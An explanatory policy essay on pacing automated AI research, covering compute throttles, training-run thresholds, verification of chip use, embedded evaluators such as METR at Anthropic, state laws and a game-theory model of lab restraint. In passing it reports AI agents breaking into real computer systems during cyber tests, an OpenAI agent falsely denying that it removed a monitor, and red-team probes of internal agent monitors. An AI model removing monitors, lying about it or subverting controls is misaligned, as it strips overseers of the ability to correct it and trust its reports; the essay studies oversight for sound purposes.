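A compute throttle limits how much computing power a lab may use for a given purpose. Unlike a limit on loss, it can restrict how many copies of a model the lab runs. Agents and the experiments they start both need chips, so whoever controls the chips can slow both.

*How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?* (2026) sets out a plan of this kind for the United States. Fist, Khan and colleagues wrote it for the Institute for Progress, a think tank, after more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the government in July for the means to pace automated research.

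### What the Institute for Progress proposes

The plan has an "if-then" form. The first step would be to name the research activities likely to cause severe harm and set thresholds for them. A lab that crossed a threshold would have incentives to move computing power and staff out of those activities. It could use them to serve users and build new applications, or for work that makes further automation safer, such as alignment research or fixing vulnerable software before attackers find it. Labs below the thresholds would carry on as they are.

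Fist and colleagues would wait until a threshold is reached because they aren't sure the danger will arrive. In August they found good evidence that labs were automating more of their research, but only limited evidence that this was speeding up AI overall. Anthropic's tests showed a faster trend, but Epoch AI's didn't. METR's November estimate for Anthropic has since strengthened the case for acceleration. Slowing down too early would also delay new medicines and economic growth.

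People who disagree about automation can also all accept a threshold. Sceptics who expect automation to stall lose little by agreeing to a limit they think it will never reach. If a plan already exists, politicians are also less likely to respond to a frightening incident with a crude measure such as a ban on new data centers. Progress under the plan could still be much faster than today's. Fist and colleagues mainly want to prevent jumps in ability like the one that came with Claude Mythos from arriving every week or day.

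The plan leaves the thresholds to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, which would also recommend how much human oversight automated research needs. According to the Institute for Progress, crossing a threshold would only "trigger consideration" of moving resources, so the government would start deciding what to do just when capabilities might be jumping every week. An automatic limit would take effect sooner, but it would need a quick and precise measure of research speed, which nobody has yet.

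The incentives are the vaguest part. Fist and colleagues leave open whether the government should try to influence where the resources go. Their most concrete idea is that CAISI could sign contracts with labs to support safety work, for instance by subsidising computing power for alignment teams. A lab that moves chips to serving customers loses less than one that switches them off, because serving customers pays for itself. But the lab can use the revenue to buy more chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) includes this loop in its models of AI progress, as a way for research to overcome a shortage of computing power.

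The plan's 23 recommendations are all preparations. Fist and colleagues chose measures that would be worthwhile even if automated research turns out to be harmless, and that wouldn't put cautious labs at a disadvantage. Congress would give CAISI at least $84 million a year, require incident reports and protect whistleblowers. Companies would voluntarily publish how often people review agents' work and how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed. Other recommendations cover cybersecurity, defences against pandemics and tighter controls on chip exports to China.

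None of the 23 would limit how an American lab uses its chips, and two would make it easier to build data centers and supply them with electricity. If nobody later sets and enforces a threshold, the plan could give American labs more computing power for automated research than they would otherwise have.

### Four kinds of throttle

A throttle can apply to four different quantities, and the choice determines what slows down.

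| Limit on | What it slows | What it doesn't limit |
|---|---|---|
| Size of one training run | The strongest model a lab can train with known methods | Better algorithms, the number of agents, and extra runs just under the limit |
| Total research computing | Experiments, agents and training together | How much research the lab gets from each chip |
| Number of agents running | The amount of work people have to check | The size of experiments, and how fast each agent works |
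| Share of computing for capabilities work | Capability research, relative to the lab's other work | Growth in the lab's total computing |

Limiting the number of agents helps reviewers most directly. The hypothetical lab has 200 hours a day for review and needs an hour to review each agent-workday, so it could keep up with about 67 agents running day and night. But an agent that works ten times as fast produces ten times as much work to review, so a limit on the agents' total output would be more reliable than a limit on their number.

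In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) prefer to limit the share of computing that goes to capabilities work. In their example, an unpaced lab uses 66% of its computing for capabilities work, while a paced lab uses 20% for that work and 51% to serve customers.

That is a large cut, but growth in the lab's total computing could undo it quickly. Once the total is 3.3 times as large, 20% of it equals 66% of the original amount. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending roughly three times as much on computing in 2026 as in 2025. At that rate, growth would cancel the cut in about 13 months, or sooner if chips get cheaper. To prevent this, the permitted share would have to keep shrinking, or the lab would also need a limit on its total computing.

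### Whether more AI labour can get around a throttle

Research takes labour from people or agents, who think of ideas and design tests, and computing power to run the tests. Limiting that computing power is less effective if agents can make up for missing experiments by thinking harder about the remaining ones.

Economists describe such trade-offs with a production function, a formula for how much output a given mix of inputs yields. In a Cobb-Douglas function, a common choice, with both inputs counting equally,

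research output = √(computing power × labour)

If a limit keeps computing power fixed and the lab gets ten times the labour, output rises by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. But if labour and computing power are strict complements, so that each idea is useless without its own experiment, extra labour adds almost nothing because the agents are all waiting for chips.

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily one input can replace the other. It is 0 for strict complements and 1 for a Cobb-Douglas production function. The table shows the factor by which research output grows if computing power stays fixed, starting from an even balance between the two inputs.

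| σ | Output with 10 times the labour | Output with 1,000 times the labour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 32 |
| 2.58 | 4.6 | 330 |

The value of σ hardly matters while AI adds a modest amount of labour. It matters a great deal if AI adds a lot, because output has a ceiling, however much labour is added, if σ is below 1 but not if it is above 1.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ in two ways from data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, with incompatible results. Measuring computing power directly gives a σ of 2.58. Counting how many experiments near the size of a full model each lab could run gives −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

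The same data can support both answers because computing got cheaper while models got bigger. The price of a unit of computing fell sharply relative to a researcher's salary, and labs shifted spending from salaries to computing, as they would if one could replace the other. But the cost of a near-full-size experiment rose relative to a salary, and labs still shifted spending towards experiments, which suggests they couldn't do without them.

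The second version seems closer to how labs work, since results from small models don't always carry over to large ones, but its data are worse. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations, and they assumed that research always uses a third as much computing as training, based on one report about OpenAI in 2024. That fits poorly with Epoch AI's estimate that most of OpenAI's research and development computing that year went to research and experiments rather than final training runs. Whitfill and Wu acknowledge that their second estimate could be badly wrong if the ratio changed much over time.

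They asked whether AI research could take off while computing power stayed fixed, as it would under a throttle. They find this implausible if σ is below 1, but possible if σ is above 1 and new ideas don't become too much harder to find.

Agents run on chips too, so a lab under a limit on total research computing can't get ten times the labour for nothing. It has to take the chips from its experiments. Suppose agents do all the labour, the lab has *C* units of research computing, and each unit spent on agents provides *a* units of labour. In the Cobb-Douglas case, the lab does best to divide the chips evenly between agents and experiments, so

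research output = √(*C*/2 × *aC*/2) = (*C*/2) × √*a*

Halving *C* therefore halves output. If people did the labour, halving the computing would leave all of them at work, and output would fall only to 71% of its original level. This throttle is stronger when AI supplies the labour. In that case, output falls in proportion to computing whatever the value of σ, as long as human labour is small enough to ignore and doubling both inputs doubles output.

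The weak point is *a*, because a limit on chips doesn't stop agents from becoming more efficient. If the labour agents provided per chip tripled every year, output would still grow by 73% a year under a fixed limit. To keep output steady, the limit would have to fall by 42% a year. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) also models a second way around the limit, in which better technology shrinks the set of research tasks that only people can do.

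Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, estimate how strong these effects are now. For progress to keep accelerating with no growth in computing or staff, each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They put the recent figure at about 9%. If that is right, progress would gradually slow if computing were frozen today. But this is a back-of-the-envelope estimate, and the figure has been rising.

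### Training runs below the legal threshold

Governments have mostly used the size of a training run to decide when their rules apply. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both define a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, the individual calculations that chips perform.

In December 2026, Anthropic's chief architect, Sam McCandlish, said that most of the Claude models the company released that year had each used less computing power than this, and many far less. 机器之心 reports that they included models that advanced the frontier. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, according to Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025). *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that McCandlish's figure also includes reinforcement learning, so the way the law counts operations doesn't explain the low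 figures.

Some of Anthropic's models may still be above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, a commenter on backslashN's post, guesses that the company's largest models, Mythos and Fable, used more than 10^26. But a rule that applies model by model would miss many strong ones, and a less visible developer might build a dangerous model without triggering the rule.

Kaplan makes a stronger claim in his December article on measuring capabilities. As 机器之心 summarises it, a developer might be able to stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26, even if it put no limit on the speed of its own research. Computing power would still matter, because the lab would use huge amounts of it for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, most of which a cap on single runs would miss.

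A cap on the size of the largest training run might help research in one respect. In Whitfill and Wu's second version, the number of useful experiments is research computing divided by the size of a frontier run. If a cap kept the largest run at its present size while research computing tripled, a lab could do three times as many near-full-size experiments. It would probably find better algorithms faster, and those would let it train stronger models within the cap.

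Lowering the threshold would help for a while. Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 since June. By one historical estimate, the computing needed for a given ability falls by two-thirds each year as algorithms improve. At that rate, a tenfold reduction in the threshold would offset about two years of progress. The Institute for Progress suggests that efficiency may now be rising at least tenfold a year, in which case the reduction would offset one year at most.

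California can adjust its definitions, which its Department of Technology must review every year. One factor the department has to consider is whether outsiders can verify who is covered. Run size meets that criterion fairly well, which is a large part of its appeal, but it is a much worse measure of danger. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10^26 by 2026 and over 200 by 2030, but such a count is a poor guide to risk if important models stay below the threshold.

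### Checking how a lab uses its chips

An inspector who knows how many chips a lab has and how long it ran them can calculate the most computing power the lab could have used. That may be enough to enforce a limit on the total. To enforce a limit on the computing power used by agents or for capabilities work, the inspector also has to know what the lab ran on the chips.

Dean and Larsen propose that each lab log every job in a database, recording the chip-hours it used, the person or agent that started it, and the code and data involved. AI and human reviewers would then sort the jobs into capabilities work and other work. The lab would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 randomly chosen projects from the second category. An outside auditor would check the results. Some of this is already under way. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace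 of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its computing.

Under this proposal, any work that improves capabilities counts as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. This rule is stricter than the safety exemption in Anthropic's waiting period and makes it harder to pass off capabilities research as safety work. But it also restricts alignment research that happens to make models more useful.

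Dean and Larsen think their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, because labs would be under great pressure to cheat. They believe extra measures could limit the error to about 6%. If that means 6% of all the lab's computing, a lab with a 20% limit could secretly exceed it by nearly a third. That might be tolerable for a domestic rule, but much less so between rivals who suspect each other.

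Renting chips elsewhere is one of the cheating methods that worry them most. Epoch AI estimates that the five best-resourced frontier developers together probably used less than half of the world's AI computing at the end of 2025, which leaves plenty outside their own allocations. A lab could also label capability research as something else. Some customers have agreements under which the lab keeps no transcripts of their work, so an auditor couldn't use transcripts to check that the work was really a customer's.

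Measuring the hardware directly would make false records harder to maintain. The Institute for Progress describes devices that infer the type of work from a data center's power use, chips with secure built-in checks, and systems that rerun a small sample of jobs to see if the results match. A trusted AI could also inspect confidential records, report only whether the lab broke the rules, and then wipe its memory.

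None of these methods is mature, and by some optimistic counts barely 50 people in the world work on them. Power readings also may not distinguish an agent designing the next model from one helping a customer write software, because both can run on the same chips in much the same way. The agents differ in what they are working on, which is the information labs most want to keep secret.

The plan therefore recommends a lot of practice before anyone relies on such tools. In one proposed contest, teams would run real AI jobs on small clusters under mock agreements, and win prizes for cheating undetected or for proving that someone else had cheated. This is a sensible way to find weaknesses, though a prize gives teams much less reason to cheat than a lead in AI would.

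Within one country, the threat of legal action may be enough to enforce a limit today. Enforcing one between countries with current methods would probably require large-scale inspections or data center shutdowns. Fist and colleagues worry that, without better tools, "pacing" could become a euphemism for pausing.

### The case for stopping the research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for a halt that could last decades. The institute has long warned that superintelligent AI could cause human extinction.

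The United States and China would lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the California threshold. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring. Members would locate existing chips, track new ones from the factory, and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100s, worth about $500,000, outside monitored sites. People could keep using today's models.

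The agreement would also outlaw research that advances AI towards superintelligence, and the case for this ban is the strongest part of the argument. Sixteen unmonitored H100s, each performing a typical 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, would take about five years to perform 10^24 operations. But if algorithms keep improving threefold a year, in three years the same ability will take a 27th of the computing, and those 16 chips could reach it in about two months. Eventually ordinary home computers would be enough. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the network design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of about seven on its own. A limit on computing power that leaves algorithms free to improve therefore gets weaker every year, and McCandlish's figures suggest that this is already happening.

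Unlike the Institute for Progress, Scher and colleagues wouldn't wait for a threshold. Their reason is that nobody can reliably predict at what scale a dangerous ability will appear, so the first clear warning may be a model that already has it. By then it is too late to limit training, and governments have to control how people run the model. They also argue that no other industry would accept a 10% chance of catastrophe, and many experts put the risk of extinction from AI at around that level.

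Scher and colleagues have substantial doubts about the halt they propose. They say the political will doesn't exist, and that a halt would give up real benefits, surrender the American lead and risk leaking secrets to inspectors. Governments could abuse the power to monitor chips and researchers, though Scher and colleagues think superintelligence in the hands of a few people would be a worse threat to freedom. A secret state project might succeed despite the halt. They also dislike restricting research and propose it only because they see no other way to make the halt last.

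If one accepts their estimate of the danger, the argument for including research is hard to rebut, but the ban would be hard to enforce. Only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for this research, and Scher and colleagues rely partly on governments being able to interview them and encourage whistleblowers. But AI agents now do a growing share of the work, and if a secret project needs only a handful of people, a government can't rely on one of them to report it. Scher and colleagues write that if AI could automate much of its own development, controls would be needed on running models as well as training them. Their agreement doesn't yet include controls on running models. A halt negotiated today would probably need them from the start, and inspectors would have to distinguish forbidden research from permitted use on the same chips.

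## Outside evaluators and audits inside the labs

If a lab promises to wait before using a new model, or to limit the computing power it uses for capabilities work, outsiders can't see whether it keeps that promise. The main proposal for checking such promises is embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access to a lab. In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to accepting them and called them the key step in making any pacing commitment verifiable.

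### What METR can see and publish

METR, the nonprofit that measured Anthropic's rate of progress, is the first to get this access, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). The Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) describes the terms. Six METR researchers have company laptops, desks in Anthropic's offices and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic encourages its staff to talk to them as they would to colleagues. Besides testing finished models, the evaluators are supposed to check that Anthropic follows its own safety practices, report incidents and examine how it trains its models.

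Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may tell readers that Anthropic required a removal and whether METR thinks it was justified.

METR published its two autumn assessments of Anthropic on weaker terms:

| Work | What METR saw | What Anthropic could do to the text |
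|---|---|---|
| Review of the risk report's misalignment section, October 20 | The internal risk report | Veto it or redact any part |
| Assessment of research speed, November 5 | Internal data, and about fifteen interviews with staff | Redact any non-public information |
| Terms announced on October 15 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see | Redact material in the preset categories |

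Anthropic redacted nothing from the October review, but it redacted most of the key evidence from the November one, as METR disclosed. The difference makes some sense, because a reviewer who has read only a risk report knows few trade secrets, while the best evidence of how fast a lab is moving could often help its competitors. The new terms will help readers only if Anthropic interprets the preset categories narrowly.

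Bot Mutiny reports that METR took no payment for the November assessment. METR has other funding, and announced in its *Updates* in August that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, concludes that it is not, mainly because of METR's social ties to AI companies rather than money. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a research center that also hosts lab staff. Gyges argues that an accountant with ties this close would have to withdraw from an audit.

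Gyges is probably right by accountants' standards, but METR doesn't behave like an auditor that depends on its client. It found Anthropic's evidence inadequate in both May and October, and said so publicly. Anthropic's other choices of evaluator raise more doubt about independence. Anthropic says evaluators should not depend on it financially or operationally, yet one of them is Accenture, a consulting firm that has had a large business partnership with Anthropic since December 2025.

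Gyges' point about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic can end the arrangement at any time, and the announced terms don't let METR stop a training run or a release. METR could quit and explain why, which would embarrass Anthropic, but it could do that only once.

### Resident bank examiners

Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The examiners have a legal right to see a bank's records, and the bank can't dismiss them. Their agencies can fine the bank, restrict its business or remove its executives.

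Even with those powers, resident examiners missed a major scandal at Wells Fargo, where staff under pressure to meet sales targets may have opened as many as 3.5 million accounts that customers hadn't asked for. In 2017, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, whose examiners worked inside the bank, published a review of its own conduct. In January 2010, the examiners had learned of about 700 whistleblower complaints about employees gaming the sales incentives. They raised this with the executive in charge, who replied that the bank encouraged such complaints and investigated them. The review found no evidence that the examiners then looked into why there were so many. The regulator did not fine the bank over the practice until 2016.

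The examiners had the information they needed but accepted a manager's explanation of it. METR's staff could easily do the same, particularly if they like the people they work beside. Rotating evaluators between labs and requiring them to check the underlying records before closing any question would help.

Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023 after supervisors found problems but didn't force the bank to fix them. It had 31 unresolved supervisory warnings at the time, about three times the average for similar banks, according to the Federal Reserve's own review. METR can't force a lab to do anything, so its warnings would be even easier to leave unresolved.

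### METR's October review

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) breaks its case on misalignment into separate claims, so an auditor can accept some and reject others. One claim is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, roughly the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. Another is that severe misalignment running through all of a model's behaviour is very unlikely to have escaped notice. A third is that if such misalignment existed, Anthropic would be only "somewhat likely" to prevent a catastrophe.

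In METR's review, Jurkovic and colleagues agreed that the overall risk was low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. They gave much less weight to alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

The reason for agreeing matters as much as the agreement. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of being dangerously misaligned, a 1% chance of being capable of a catastrophe if it is, and a 50% chance of getting past the safeguards. The risk is then

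0.10 × 0.01 × 0.50 = 0.0005, or one in 2,000.

If a later model is just as likely to be misaligned and to get past the safeguards, but has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the risk is one in 40. An auditor who accepted the earlier model's risk because its capabilities were limited would have to redo the assessment for every much stronger model. Good evidence about alignment or monitoring might remain useful for longer.

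The internal version of the report, which METR could read, included examples that Anthropic left out of the public version. Those examples led METR to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The public version therefore gave readers too much confidence in a safeguard that will matter more as models become more capable.

Anthropic was also less certain in the internal version than in the public one that AI had not yet doubled the pace of its research. Brinsa reports that METR suggested "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Both omissions made Anthropic's position look more comfortable than it was. That doesn't prove Anthropic made them for that reason, since details about monitoring could help someone evade it. But an auditor who can't publish the withheld evidence should at least report whether it strengthens or weakens the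 company's case, as METR did.

The review came out 97 days after July 15, when Anthropic fixed the list of models the report covers. Even a 90-day waiting period, the longest Amodei proposed, would have ended by then.

METR's review of Anthropic's February report had a similar problem. METR would probably have disagreed with the report's conclusion if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating research in any important field in the months since Anthropic released it. The delay made METR's conclusion more reliable, but only because people were already using the model.

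Embedded evaluators could give a short opinion before a lab starts using a model internally and publish the full review later. METR already tests some models before their public release, but a lab's own researchers may have been using a model for weeks by then.

### Checking what a lab does

METR based its October review on Anthropic's risk report alone and calls the review relatively lightweight. An auditor who reads only documents is much like the FAA engineers who certified the 737 MAX without knowing about the ten-second simulator test. Two other projects with METR show how much more an auditor can learn from a lab's records and systems.

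In July, Anthropic searched about 141,000 transcripts of cybersecurity tests for cases where its models had broken into real computer systems, and found three. It used an AI agent because there were so many transcripts. In August, while collecting transcripts to share with METR, staff came across a set that the search had missed, which contained a fourth break-in from January, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million that looked relevant, and found no other case as serious.

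The need to hand over a complete set of transcripts was enough to reveal that some were missing, which METR hadn't spotted itself.

Auditors can also test a lab's safeguards by attacking them. In early 2026, a METR employee spent three weeks trying to get past some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring agents and found several new vulnerabilities. One person from METR and one from Redwood Research did a similar three-week test at OpenAI and also found several vulnerabilities. A document review is unlikely to find vulnerabilities that the lab doesn't know about.

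### What an auditor of automated research could count

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) worries that it is too early to talk of verifying and auditing. Unlike financial auditors, who can check accounts against agreed rules, auditors of AI labs have no standard claims about risk to confirm or refute, and no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control.

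That is a strong objection to auditing alignment, but human review is easier to measure. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) propose 14 measures of how far AI has automated a lab's research and how this affects oversight. They define oversight as understanding the research process and exercising informed control over it. Their concern is the "oversight gap", the difference between how much oversight the work needs and how much it gets. A lab can have plenty of skilled reviewers and still have a large gap if it doesn't use them.

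Several of the measures would be especially useful to an auditor:

- **Staff time** is how researchers divide their hours between tasks, including checking agents' work.
- **Compute use** is how the lab divides its computing power between purposes.
- **Capital share** is the part of research spending that goes to capital, such as computing, and not to people. A rising share is consistent with automation, but also with bigger experiments.
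- **Permission lists** record what agents are allowed to do.
- **Oversight failures** include cases where an AI subverts the lab's controls, and errors that reviewers missed. Finding the missed errors means going back over old decisions, which Chan and colleagues rate as the most laborious measure for a company to track.

An auditor could combine three of these to find out whether human review had become a formality. The figures below are invented for the hypothetical lab with 100 research staff.

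| | January | July |
|---|---|---|
| Agent-workdays per day | 310 | 1,200 |
| Staff hours spent on review per day | 155 | 120 |
| Review time per agent-workday | 30 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Kinds of action agents may take without approval | 10 | 40 |
| Required approvals that a person gave | 100% | 100% |
| Known serious faults that reviewers caught | 60% | 15% |

The lab could truthfully report in both months that a person had approved everything its rules required. But the staff-time records show that each agent-workday got a fifth as much attention in July. If that is because better tools let people check the same work in less time, reviewers should still be catching about 60% of the faults. The permission lists also show that the rules now require approval for less of the work.

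An embedded evaluator could collect the data for the last row directly, by rechecking a random sample of approved work or planting faults. The data for the other rows takes less expertise to collect but is easier to manipulate. A manager who wants better numbers can tell staff to log more hours as review, so the evaluator should compare the logged hours with the review system's records.

Automation also makes auditing easier in one way. Chan and colleagues point out that agents leave detailed logs and that a lab can monitor agents continuously, which human employees would be unlikely to accept. An auditor can therefore reconstruct what an agent did much better than what a human researcher did, provided the agents can't alter the logs.

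### How many auditors this would take

METR's November assessment of one question at one lab took the equivalent of two and a half people eleven weeks, or 27.5 person-weeks. Answering four such questions at each of five labs every quarter would take 80 assessments a year, or 2,200 person-weeks, which is about 48 people working full time. At $500,000 each, they would cost $24 million a year, which is very little for this industry.

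Qualified evaluators are harder to find than funding. An evaluator must be able to spot a flaw in a training process that the lab's own experts missed, and labs want to hire anyone who can do that. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Hugging Face is in early talks to become an evaluator, and its policy chief, Irene Solaiman, says that expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access.

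Relying on one small organisation also creates security risks. METR had two security incidents this year, including the theft of a key to public AI models. It believes the attackers got nothing sensitive, but an evaluator that holds several labs' secrets is an attractive target. But a shared evaluator can compare labs. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) assessed the risks from agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, with the participation of all four companies.

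### What the law requires

Three sets of rules reach at least some of what labs do with models before release.

| Rules | From when | What they require |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 1, 2026 | Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework that covers catastrophic risk from internal use. They must also send the state summaries of their assessments of that risk, every three months unless they set another reasonable schedule |
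| New York's RAISE Act | January 1, 2027 | A similar framework, and reports of safety incidents within 72 hours |
| The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI | The AI Act's duties began on August 2, 2025, and enforcement a year later | Signatories assess the most serious risks throughout a model's life, report to the EU's AI Office, and in most cases use independent outside evaluators |

None of the three requires a person to review automated research.

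SB 53 comes closest because it requires developers' frameworks to cover the risk that a model used internally gets around the developer's oversight, but a developer could meet that requirement by describing automated monitors. The law also doesn't require independent audits. An earlier version would have required them from 2030, but legislators dropped that provision.

Developers must also report "critical safety incidents" to California, normally within 15 days. These include a model deceiving its developer to subvert monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The OpenAI agent that falsely denied removing a monitor may or may not qualify, and OpenAI would be the first to decide. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, a very small sum for a frontier developer.

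New York's law places its new AI office in the department that supervises the state's banks, so the office may be able to learn from experienced examiners.

The EU code is voluntary, though it describes one way to comply with the binding AI Act. The code lists a model's ability to automate AI research as a possible source of serious risk. But the Act mainly covers models that a company puts on the European market. If a lab uses a model only for its own research in California, the code may not apply until the lab prepares to release that model or a successor.

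A law that makes companies follow their own frameworks also gives them a reason to promise little. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, criticises Anthropic for writing a separate, weaker "frontier compliance framework" with no binding provisions on internal deployment. Amodei defends the document as necessary for flexibility. Flexibility is a fair reason to leave detailed research procedures out of a legal document, but a weak reason to leave out every binding commitment on internal deployment. Calvin also objects to a draft bill Anthropic shared with Congress that would have overridden significant parts of state law. Amodei agrees that the company could have handled this better.

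Chan and colleagues suggest that governments set up confidential reporting, perhaps publishing only totals for the whole industry. They suggest starting with AI's use in high-stakes decisions, cases of AI subverting controls, compute use and capital share. Those figures would show how much research a lab had automated, but not whether anyone was still checking it. To find that out, a regulator would also need the staff-time records and the rate at which reviewers catch faults.

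## Agreements among competing labs and governments

Auditors can check whether a lab keeps its promises, but a lab that fears its rivals will avoid promises that would put it at a disadvantage. During 2026, lab employees, executives and governments tried several ways to address this problem.

### What the July letter asks for

On July 28, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They wrote that AI research might soon accelerate beyond people's ability to understand or control the results, and that every company and country is under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI development.

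By late that day, 1,134 people had signed, 267 of them anonymously, according to a copy of the list in *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026). Anthropic employed 533 of them, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. Willison (2026) gives a total of 1,324 in early August. The signatories include Amodei, Pachocki and Kaplan, and both Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the statement. *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* (thezvi) reports that about 10% of Anthropic's staff signed, compared with 3% of OpenAI's and 2% of Google DeepMind's, based on rough headcounts from LinkedIn.

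The signatories didn't ask anyone to slow down yet. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who talked to many of them, said they want only the option of a pause (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The statement doesn't specify what should trigger a slowdown, how large it should be or who should decide. It also doesn't mention human extinction, although some signatories worry about it.

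Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute calls the statement's wording "softpedaling". He argues that if engineers disagreed about a bridge's safety as much as experts disagree about AI's, the authorities would close it immediately. thezvi also wanted stronger wording, but thinks the vagueness allowed so many people to sign. That is probably right, but it also means the signatories have not agreed on when to slow down. Some want to do so this year, while others want a tool for a distant emergency.

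### A game between two labs

Suppose two labs each choose whether to restrain their research or race. The payoffs below are invented and combine each lab's profits with how safe it expects to be.

| | Lab B restrains | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A restrains** | A gets 3, B gets 3 | A gets 0, B gets 4 |
| **Lab A races** | A gets 4, B gets 0 | A gets 1, B gets 1 |

Whatever Lab B does, Lab A gets one point more by racing, and the same is true for Lab B. Both therefore race and get 1 point each, although each would have gotten 3 if neither had raced. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* uses that name for the labs' situation.

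Verification lets each lab make its restraint conditional on the other's, even though the payoffs stay the same. If each could instantly see and match the other's choice, neither could race alone, and both would prefer restraining together, with a payoff of 3 each, to racing together, with a payoff of 1 each.

In practice, checking compliance takes time. Suppose the labs receive these payoffs every quarter, the agreement has no end date, and each lab looks 12 quarters ahead. Keeping the agreement is worth 12 × 3 = 36. A lab that cheats gets 4 a quarter until its rival notices, then 1 a quarter because both race. If the rival notices after one quarter, cheating is worth only 4 + 11 = 15. The cheater would have to stay hidden for eight quarters to break even, so fairly slow checks could be good enough.

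That result depends on whether the honest lab can catch up. If one quarter of secret racing gave the cheater a permanent lead, the cheater might get 4 every quarter, or 48 in total, and the agreement would fail. Recursive self-improvement makes such a lead more likely, so labs need quicker checks as research speeds up.

A law can change the payoffs directly. If the regulator detects every violation and imposes a 2-point penalty, racing yields 2 points instead of 4 against a restrained rival, and −1 instead of 1 against a racing rival. Each lab then does better by restraining itself, whatever the other does. If the regulator catches only one violation in four, the penalty has to exceed 4 points to outweigh the one-point gain from racing. California's maximum penalty of $1 million under SB 53 would be much too small to deter racing.

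**A third lab outside the agreement** makes joint restraint less valuable, because that lab can take the members' customers and may build something dangerous anyway. If its progress costs each member *L* points, restraint is worth 3 − *L* to each of them. The members prefer this to a race, which is worth 1, as long as *L* is below 2. But *L* grows as the outsider catches up, so an agreement that makes sense for one year may not be worth keeping for three.

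### How much labs will slow down alone

OpenAI paused training in September and Anthropic has delayed its next model, although according to this game no lab should slow down alone. The game therefore does not describe the labs exactly. A real lab can choose how much to slow down, and a short delay may benefit it even if its rivals carry on.

In the game, a lab scores one point less by holding back than by racing. A delay of a few weeks might lose the lab a tenth of a point, while preventing another hacking incident might gain it two-tenths. As the delay gets longer, the lab loses more points and each extra week helps less, because it has already fixed the most urgent problems.

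OpenAI's and Anthropic's actions fit this version of the game. OpenAI's pause probably lasted less than eight weeks, and Lifland estimates that Anthropic's delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only a few days. Neither has yet accepted a delay long enough to lose its place near the front. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) reports that Anthropic wrote in June that it expected to slow or temporarily pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same.

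The two companies also had some reason to expect others to join them. On September 12, the day Amodei published his first pacing essay, Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed with him. By contrast, tens of thousands of people signed a 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but no lab paused.

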